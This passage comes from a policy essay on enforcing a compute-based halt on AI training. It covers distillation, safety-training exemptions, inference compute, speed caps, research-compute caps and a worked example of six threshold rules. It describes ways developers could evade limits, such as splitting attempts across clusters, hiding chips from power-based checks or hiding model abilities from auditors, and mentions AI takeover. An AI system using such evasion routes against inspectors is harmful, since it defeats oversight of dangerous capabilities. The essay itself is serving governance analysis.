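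But always counting the teacher's compute would be much too broad. A model that learned to sort emails from a few thousand of the teacher's answers would have the same 10^26 FLOP added to its total as a close copy of the teacher. Web pages also contain a lot of text written by AI models, so almost every new model would count as having a large teacher.

A better approach is to regulate distillation directly. During a halt, the rule could forbid developers from training on more than a set number of tokens generated by the trigger model or any other model in the band, however little compute the student uses. Companies could partly enforce this by watching for customers who request answers in bulk, and the access restrictions that Alaga and Schuett propose would help. If the teacher's weights are public, though, anyone can run the model privately, so inspectors would have to examine the student's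 training data.

Distillation within one company is easier to handle. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding from the same base model, then used them to write training data for the final model. After training on this data, the final model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. Inspectors should add the specialists' RL to the final model's total. Otherwise, a developer could train six specialists, each just under the post-training limit, and combine what they had learned.

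Developers may use larger models to teach smaller ones at the frontier too. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from Anthropic's larger Mythos 5. If developers do this routinely, a small new model's training compute predicts its capabilities even less well.

### Leaving room for safety training

A strict limit on post-training would also restrict safety training. Kaplan notes that RL also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a test shows that a model will help people make a weapon, its developer may want to retrain it to refuse. A halt that forbids this would block the repair it is meant to allow time for.

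Separating safety training from other training is difficult. DeepSeek combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single RL stage, because training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier. An inspector who sees only the chips can't tell how much of that stage is for safety.

The objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary safety training, which can take little compute. DeepSeek-V3's whole post-training, including alignment with human preferences, took about a twentieth of the 10^23 FLOP that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow. Even a model with ten times as many active parameters could get the same training within the limit. Teaching an AI agent to behave well over tasks that last for hours would probably take far more compute, since the agent has to attempt many such tasks.

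The institute's agreement allows for exemptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Evaluations are easy to exempt because testing a model doesn't change it. Safety training would need a separate exemption, and a broad one would be easy to abuse. For instance, rewarding a model for fixing software honestly also makes it better at fixing software.

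A narrower exemption could require developers to submit their training tasks and scoring rules in advance and stay within an agreed amount of compute. The inspector would then repeat the test that triggered the halt, with the model's refusals disabled as far as possible, because a model that has learned to refuse may still have the dangerous skill. If the retrained version scored higher than the original, the developer could not release it or train it further.

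## Inference-time compute and limits on total computing use

A halt on every kind of training can still leave people free to run existing models. With more compute per task, a model below the band may be able to do what the trigger model did, though each task would cost more.

### How more compute improves the answers

A model can also combine longer reasoning with more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes tree-of-thought, in which the model follows several lines of reasoning at once and develops the promising ones. Teams of agents do something similar on a larger scale, with copies of a model working on parts of a problem or checking each other's work.

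The gain from separate attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. When each has a probability p of success,

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose two models each succeed on 2% of single attempts. Model A has a 2% chance on every task, while Model B has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
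|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The two models score the same on a benchmark that allows one attempt, and nearly the same with ten. With more attempts, Model B's score levels off at 50%, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the model cannot do at all.

These figures also assume that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. This is easy if the task is to break into a computer, since the attack either works or doesn't, but much harder if the task is to design a pathogen, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Without a check, the user can take the most common answer, but that helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, more attempts make the user more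 likely to choose the wrong answer.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues mention two limits on longer reasoning. Models can only handle text up to a maximum length, and they have difficulty using all of a very long text. Each new token also takes more compute as the text grows, because the model has to compare it with everything before it.

Across many tasks, accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a simplified mathematical model. If a tenfold increase in compute adds five percentage points, adding another five takes another tenfold increase. The trend must eventually end because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it can level off well before that, as it does with model B.

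In game-playing programs, training and search can partly replace each other. IBM's Deep Blue examined over 100 million chess positions a second, using rules that people had largely written by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were promising and beat the best human players at Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, was still much weaker without search. For language models, longer reasoning accounts for part of the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the capability indexes.

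### What a halt on training leaves open

Suppose a trigger model trained with 10^26 FLOP succeeds at 60% of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt. Model A, trained with 10^25 FLOP, needs 46 attempts per task to do as well. If it has 100 billion active parameters and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, then

46 × 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^4) ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP

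An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would do that much work in about 77 minutes. Training the smaller model saved 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so its user could attempt roughly 200 million tasks before the extra attempts used up the saving. Someone who needs only a few successes would barely notice the extra computing, but attacking thousands of targets at once would take many times more chips than with the trigger model, so the smaller model is still less dangerous in that respect.

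*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling or deeper reasoning. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. If they were right for the capability that triggered a halt, a regulator would need a margin of k = 100 to cover the smaller model's training run. Even with that margin, the halt would not affect a model that had already finished training.

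The cost per task also falls over time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. If that rate continued, a method that cost 46 times too much at the start of a halt would cost less than five times too much 18 months later.

A regulator should therefore repeat the failed test on existing models at several levels of inference compute, for instance with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per task. This would distinguish models like B, which reach a ceiling, from models like A, which do not. The regulator could use the results to determine which existing models need restrictions during the halt and how far below the trigger model the lower edge has to be.

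### Measures at the point of use

Ansari finds that none of the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order or the UK's emerging code of practice attaches any duty to inference. Ansari also rates 20 measures that could apply when people use a model. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These include counting the tokens in each request, linking requests to a verified account, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and suspending a customer.

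These ratings show that the technology exists, but not that it is ready for a regulator to use. They are also mostly Ansari's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 measures, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

Ansari considers 13 of the 20 measures adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because the state can leave out the provider's meters and filters. Much the same is true of anyone who runs a public model on their own chips. Retraining a model can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but not the limits that a cloud provider enforces separately.

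For a halt, the most useful combination would be token counts, verified accounts and a cap on how much compute each customer can use on models close to the trigger model. Today's limits are far too loose. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, so under that limit alone, a customer could start all 46 attempts within a minute. Accounts would need to be verified because customers could otherwise spread their attempts over many of them.

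Counting tokens reveals less about customers than reading their requests, but a provider can't use the count to distinguish an attacker from a company testing its own software, so a strict cap would slow both. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the requests. Ansari thinks the law on this is closer to communications surveillance law than to financial reporting law, and whether privacy law would permit it is still unsettled.

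### One score for training and use

Since performance tends to rise with the logarithm of both kinds of compute, a rule could combine them into one score:

score = log10(training FLOP) + w × log10(inference FLOP per task)

The weight w sets how far inference compute can make up for less training compute. A halt would then cover any system whose score is no more than a margin below the trigger model's.

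Suppose the trigger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and used 10^16 per task when it failed the test. With w = 0.5, it scores 26 + 8 = 34. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 33 with the same inference compute, and reaches 34 when a user spends 10^18 FLOP per task. Other weights give very different answers:

| Weight w | Inference needed to offset ten times less training | Time per task on one H100 at 10% of peak |
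|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 2.8 hours |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times as much | 12 days |

No single weight w fits every task. For model B, a few dozen extra attempts improve results as much as a lot of extra training would, but attempts beyond 100 add almost nothing. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability, so w would too. Better methods for choosing among attempts would raise w during the halt. A regulator could estimate w from the repeated tests described above, but the estimate would apply only to the danger tested and would eventually go out of date.

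The other difficulty is that use has no natural end. A developer can report one total when a training run finishes, but the owner of a finished model can always run it for longer. The score therefore depends on the compute budget as well as the model, and the same model could move in or out of the band as its budget changes. The regulator would have to assume a maximum budget for every model or limit how much compute users may use. A limit per task also gives people a reason to divide one large task into many small ones.

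In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a way of counting compute that would make such splitting harder. In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre defines the compute behind an output as every computation that could have changed it, including the training of every model involved. If one AI's output feeds into another's, the count covers the chain back to the last point where a person made a significant change.

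This would catch a user who splits a job into 100 requests and combines the answers. But Aguirre adds up FLOP without taking logarithms, and training uses so much more compute that inference barely changes the total. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, raising the compute per task from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP increases the total by about a ten-millionth. A limit on this total would hardly restrict use of the model, so Aguirre proposes a separate limit on speed.

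### Caps on speed

Aguirre would prohibit any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP/s and require reporting from 10^18 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten list stricter limits from *A Narrow Path*, with licensing from 10^17 FLOP/s and a prohibition at 10^19. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so the two prohibitions correspond to roughly 100,000 and 10,000 of these chips.

A speed cap limits how much computing a system can do in a given time, however long its owner keeps it running. It therefore suits inference better than a limit on total computation, and an inspector can check it by counting connected chips without knowing what they are computing. If the cap applied to whole clusters, it would slow training too. Even with a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 11.5 days.

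Both proposals limit training to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster running at Aguirre's speed cap would reach that limit in 116 days, while one running at the cap in *A Narrow Path* would take 3.2 years. The speed cap in *A Narrow Path* would therefore stop most developers long before the training limit did, which suits the plan's aim of preventing anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

For a halt, though, both caps are extremely loose. A cluster with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, running at 10% of that peak, could generate about 5 million tokens a second with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. That is enough for 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow a million copies. Aguirre, who wants to prevent runaway superintelligence, concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause acute risks unless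 the limit is quite low. A cap low enough to make 46 attempts at a hacking task difficult would have to cover single chips.

Lower caps would mean watching many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate to put the number of data centres worldwide that draw as much power as 100 H100s at 10,000 to 30,000. Most would not be running large AI models, but a regulator would have to find out which ones were. They warn that if builders hid their sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection. They roughly estimate that a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have no known owner.

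Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Each chip could have a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also need a new licence after a set number of operations, so a regulator could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence. Aguirre thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version.

Limits on connections between chips would work best against tasks that require many chips to communicate closely. Chips running separate attempts at a problem hardly need to communicate, so someone could split the attempts across ten small clusters and compare the results afterwards. Aguirre's definition would count all ten clusters towards the speed of a single system, but a chip could not detect from its own connections that the other clusters were part of that system.

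### Capping the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, rather than the size of its training runs or clusters. The cap would cover training, experiments, data generation, and any internal use of AI that supports them. The company would shift the rest of its compute to serving customers, safety research, and monitoring for misuse.

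In one illustration, the change cuts a company's capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%. The company trains on some customer data, and the compute that produced this data also counts towards the cap.

The plan depends on records that outsiders can trust. A company would log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type, hours used and, for most kinds of work, the model and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. According to the plan's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check them.

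Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown. A company might use chips that the auditor doesn't know about or label capabilities research as something else. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than allowed.

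Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

The estimate depends on when the explosion would otherwise have come. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median forecast as July 2027 for AI that outperforms top human experts, and says the project's model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. When ronbodkin adapted the model so that AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in the real world, the date moved to February 2029. If that version is closer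 to the truth, a cap in January 2027 would begin two years before the explosion instead of six months, and the delay could be quite different.

Growth in compute also weakens a cap on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research. Cutting that share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute grows by 180% a year, research compute returns to its original level after about 17 months. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research compute at the reduced level.

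### What these limits solve and what they cost

A cap on research compute avoids the problem of comparing runs because it applies equally whether a developer trains one large model or a hundred small ones, builds on an old base model, or uses its compute for synthetic data. It therefore addresses Kaplan's point that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. The cap also slows the search for better methods, which a halt on large runs mostly does not affect. Lifland considers this a major advantage because it limits the overhang (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026).

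However, the cap would not stop a particular dangerous run. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and may use 15% of them for capabilities research. At 30% utilisation, that 15% could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days. A developer under the cap could train another model as large as the trigger model within a month if it put other research aside.

Lifland and colleagues describe a stricter version that would work as a halt, in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. This rule needs no margin, efficiency rate or decision about what counts as capabilities research. They see it as a stopgap, to be followed by minimum shares of perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so auditors would not have to decide whether it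 was genuine.

A regulator would still have to decide which companies this rule covers. Covering everyone would stop a hospital from training a small model to read scans, while covering only the leading companies would let others train models at any scale, including the trigger model's. Deciding which companies are comparable is easier than deciding which training runs are, because there are far fewer large developers than training runs and most of those developers are well known. But the regulator would still need a limit on run size for everyone else.

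Even a cap on research alone would stop some harmless work. Larsen and Dean would count anything that makes AI more capable toward the cap, including safety research with that side effect, though they acknowledge many unclear cases. A medical AI project inside a large company might have to compete with the company's main research for a share of the 15%.

Outsiders would also learn a lot about each developer's business. The log would record what data each experiment used, and would include transcripts of customers' conversations unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep them. Lifland replies that almost any limit needs similar records. Even a simple ban on large runs depends on evidence that no one is training on unmonitored chips. Enforcing any halt would therefore involve some of this intrusion, although checking the size of a run requires much less detail than judging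 the purpose of every job.

Another option is to restrict which models do the research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as this delay, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long run. Neither would stop other developers from reproducing the trigger model, so both are better for slowing progress in general than for containing one known danger.

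The effect on customers depends on where the compute goes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on how much Gan assumes safety research helps, but they are a reason to ask why Larsen and Dean would give most of the freed compute to customers.

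A halt gives a more specific reason to worry about that choice. In their illustration, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. Cheaper and more plentiful inference is what someone needs to make a model below the band perform like the trigger model. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) combines limits on research compute with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. The tax would discourage this use, but it would deter ordinary customers more than a determined attacker. If a regulator moved compute from research to customers during a halt, it would do better to exclude models that pass the repeated danger test only when given few attempts, or to cap how many attempts each customer can buy.

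## One halt worked through under each definition

In this invented example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP triggers a halt by failing a test for a dangerous capability. That size is realistic for 2026, judging by what 机器之心 reports about the year's Claude models. The margin k is 3, so the lower edge in raw FLOP is 2 × 10^25. The trigger model's method is the reference for efficiency, so its A is 1. The halt begins on the day the model finishes training.

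Five developers have plans that the regulator must rule on:

- The inefficient run would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a method a quarter as efficient as the trigger model's.
- The efficient run would use 10^25 FLOP, with a method four times as efficient.
- The upgrade would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training to an existing base model that took 4 × 10^25. Both stages have the trigger model's efficiency.
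- The small model already exists and took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its owner wants to run it with 100 times the usual inference compute.
- The late run would start 18 months into the halt and use 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Efficiency has risen tenfold a year in the meantime.

Suppose the inefficient run would fall well short of the dangerous capability and the other four planned runs would reach it. The regulator doesn't know this when it applies the rule.

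### Working out the verdicts

If the regulator counts each run's raw FLOP separately, only the inefficient run is large enough to be halted. The efficient run uses half the threshold compute, the upgrade a quarter, and the late run a tenth. The small model needs no new training, so the regulator has no FLOP to count for it.

A cumulative count adds the base model's compute to the upgrade:

(4 × 10^25) + (5 × 10^24) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

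This is more than twice the edge, so the upgrade has to stop. The other verdicts stay the same.

Not everyone would count this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If the halt allowed the same 15%, the upgrade could go ahead, because it adds only 12.5%.

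The 15% allowance comes from a pre-training scaling law in which cutting the loss by 2%, taken as the smallest statistically detectable improvement, requires 14.4% more compute. But reinforcement learning can add far more capability per FLOP than a pre-training law implies. OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o despite an almost equal loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. An allowance of 15% therefore looks too generous for a halt.

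The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. The upgrade would use 50 times the 10^23 FLOP that the treaty allows for post-training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the treaty gives a figure for post-training.

Effective compute multiplies each run's FLOP by the efficiency of its method:

Inefficient run: (3 × 10^25) × 0.25 = 7.5 × 10^24  
Efficient run: (10^25) × 4 = 4 × 10^25  
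Upgrade, new compute only: (5 × 10^24) × 1 = 5 × 10^24  
Late run: (2 × 10^24) × 10^1.5 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25

The cutoff is still 2 × 10^25, so the inefficient run and the upgrade can go ahead, while the efficient run and the late run have to stop. The late run counts as slightly larger than the trigger model, but the inspector has to measure the developer's method again after 18 months to find that out.

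A tightening edge in raw FLOP affects only the late run, because the other developers start on the first day. After 18 months the edge is:

g = 3: (2 × 10^25) / 3^1.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP  
g = 10: (2 × 10^25) / 10^1.5 ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The late run's 2 × 10^24 FLOP is below the edge if g is 3 and above it if g is 10.

For a limit on pre-training loss, the regulator has to know what loss the trigger model's method would reach with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On the loss curve used earlier, with b = 0.15, the removable part of that loss is 18% larger than the trigger model's. The regulator also needs a forecast for each new pre-training run, based on small test models. The forecast would be 37% above the trigger model's figure for the inefficient run, 6% above for the efficient run and about 1% below for the late run. The last two fall below the 18% limit, so they have to stop.

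For the upgrade, the regulator needs the loss of the existing base model. That loss is 6% above the trigger model's, well inside the cutoff, but the upgrade has to stop only if the limit also covers post-training. For the small model, the regulator would need to know what the model can achieve with extra inference, which the loss does not measure.

The table gives the verdicts for k = 3 and notes those that change for k = 10. Only the cumulative rule counts the base model's compute, and the loss limit applies only to pre-training.

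| Rule | Inefficient run | Efficient run | Upgrade | Small model | Late run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Halted | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |
| Cumulative FLOP | Halted | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Halted | Not covered | Allowed |
| Effective compute | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Halted | Allowed | Not covered | Halted |
| Tightening edge, g = 3 | Halted | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed (halted at k = 10) |
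| Tightening edge, g = 10 | Halted | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Allowed | Not covered | Halted |
| Pre-training loss | Allowed (halted at k = 10) | Halted | Allowed | Not covered | Halted |

### How much depends on k and g

Raising k to 10 lowers the starting edge to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This improves every rule based on raw or cumulative FLOP, because the efficient run now has to stop. It makes the rules based on effective compute and loss worse, because they now stop the harmless inefficient run without catching any more dangerous ones. A rule that measures efficiency more accurately should therefore have a smaller margin.

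If the regulator counts raw FLOP, the verdict on the efficient run changes at k = 6. If it counts effective compute, the verdict on the inefficient run changes at k = 8. If it counts the upgrade alone, the upgrade falls just below the cutoff even at k = 10, and stopping it would take a k of 12.

A larger k also stops runs unrelated to these five. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26, so lowering the threshold tenfold roughly doubles the number of models covered. By that ratio, going from k = 3 to k = 10 would cover nearly 50% more models. The projection assumes that no halt is in force.

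The late run is the only plan whose verdict depends on g. With k = 3, the edge falls far enough in 18 months to stop the late run only if g is at least 4.6, and published estimates lie on both sides of that figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of about 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 37. Ho and colleagues found rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, by directly comparing models of similar capability, but they considered the method quite unreliable. A larger margin gives some protection against a bad guess at g, because with k = 10 any g above 2.1 is enough to stop the late run.

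A schedule can also overestimate efficiency gains. If efficiency had risen only threefold a year, the late run would be equivalent to about 10^25 FLOP using the trigger model's method, a sixth of what the trigger model used. A schedule with a g of 10 would still stop it, along with every other run above 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

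Effective compute also has a weakness, because it depends on measuring A accurately. The efficient run escapes the halt if the inspector measures its A as less than 2 instead of 4, and the late run escapes if the inspector measures less than 10 instead of 32. In the earlier example of two methods with different slopes, small test runs gave an A of 4 when the true value at full scale was 25, and an error that large would exempt either run from the halt.

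### The two errors under each rule

With k = 3, the raw count gets all five plans wrong. It stops the only harmless one, the inefficient run, and allows the four dangerous ones. A tightening edge with g = 3 also gets all five wrong. With g = 10 it stops the late run, and a cumulative count stops the upgrade, but both still stop the inefficient run needlessly.

Effective compute and pre-training loss cause no needless halts in this example. They miss the upgrade and the small model.

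These plans were chosen because they are awkward, so the totals exaggerate how often a raw count would fail. Every rule in the table would stop a rival who used the trigger model's method and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But awkward cases may become common during a halt, because developers who can't start large runs have good reason to look for plans like the efficient run and the upgrade.

A regulator could catch the efficient run without measuring A if the run owes its advantage to an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model, for example by distillation. The regulator could then count the efficient run as up to 10^26 FLOP and stop it. This would not work if the advantage came from better algorithms or human-written data.

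### What an inspector would have to see

A raw FLOP rule requires the least access, but inspectors still need to know the number of chips, how long they ran, their utilisation and the number format. The format matters because Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Inspectors also have to tell training from inference, because otherwise a data centre that only serves customers could look like a large training run. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

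Power readings alone are a poor substitute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and the cheater faced the tightest restrictions considered, the figure fell to 0.059.

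Suppose a site has a declared capacity of 10^25 FLOP over the inspection period. If the inspector had only power readings, the owner could hide at least 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to do the late run twice. Under the best conditions, the owner could hide no more than 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the edge after 18 months with a g of 10. At a site ten times larger, though, the owner could hide the late run even under the best conditions. Repeating the declared work also requires giving inspectors the code and data, which removes much of the privacy that makes a raw count attractive.

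For a cumulative count, inspectors also have to confirm which base model the developer started from and find a reliable compute figure for it, including any earlier post-training. Records of the new run don't contain this information, so developers would have to pass on compute records with their models.

A tightening edge requires only one more fact about a run, its start date. But the regulator also has to estimate g, which takes evidence about the whole field. If that estimate is too low, inspecting the late run's chips more closely won't correct it.

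Measuring effective compute requires access to the training method. Inspectors have to run the developer's code and data at several small sizes, repeat this when the method changes, and check the real run's loss against the forecast.

In practice, a loss limit may require about as much access as an effective compute limit, even though inspectors can measure loss just by running a partly trained model on a shared secret text. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. To catch subtler tricks, they expect auditors to read the pre-training algorithms and datasets, and possibly to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance when a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

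Barnett describes two fallbacks for governments that don't trust any of these checks. They could demand full visibility into every job on the chips, or have the owner switch the chips off while inspectors from rival states confirm it. Switching them off would enforce every rule in the table, but it would end the ordinary use of AI on those chips.

### Rules that work together

Combining effective compute with a cumulative count fills the gaps in each. The inspector multiplies each stage's compute by the efficiency of its method and adds the results, which gives 4.5 × 10^25 for the upgrade. With k = 3, the combined rule gives the right verdict on all four training plans. The rule is hard to apply when the base model is old or came from another developer, because the original method may no longer be available for testing. In that case, the inspector could estimate the base model's effective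 compute from its loss.

Combining a loss limit with a separate limit on post-training gives the same four results. The loss limit stops the efficient run and the late run but lets the inefficient run proceed. A post-training limit of 10^24 FLOP stops the upgrade.

A cumulative count with a tightening edge is cruder but keeps developers' methods private. With k = 10 and g = 3, it stops the efficient run, the upgrade and the late run. It also stops the inefficient run, whose developer could then ask for an inspection to show that its A is only 0.25. This pair seems the most practical for a halt that has to start quickly, because inspectors would need to see a developer's methods only if the developer asked for its run to be released from the halt.

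None of the training rules covers the small model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. If that reduction takes the full 1,000-fold increase and the relationship follows a power law, 100 times more inference compute is equivalent to roughly 20 times more training compute. The small model would then perform like one trained with about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the trigger model used. For mathematics and coding, the lower end of their range gives a factor of only 10, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They warn that the experiments behind these estimates were not designed to measure this effect.

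A margin of 20 would stop the training of new models of this size, but not the use of the existing one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run. Barnett adds that heavy inference may sometimes need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. That helps if the owner wants all the answers at once, but an owner who can wait 100 days could do the same work with a hundredth of the chips needed to finish in one day.
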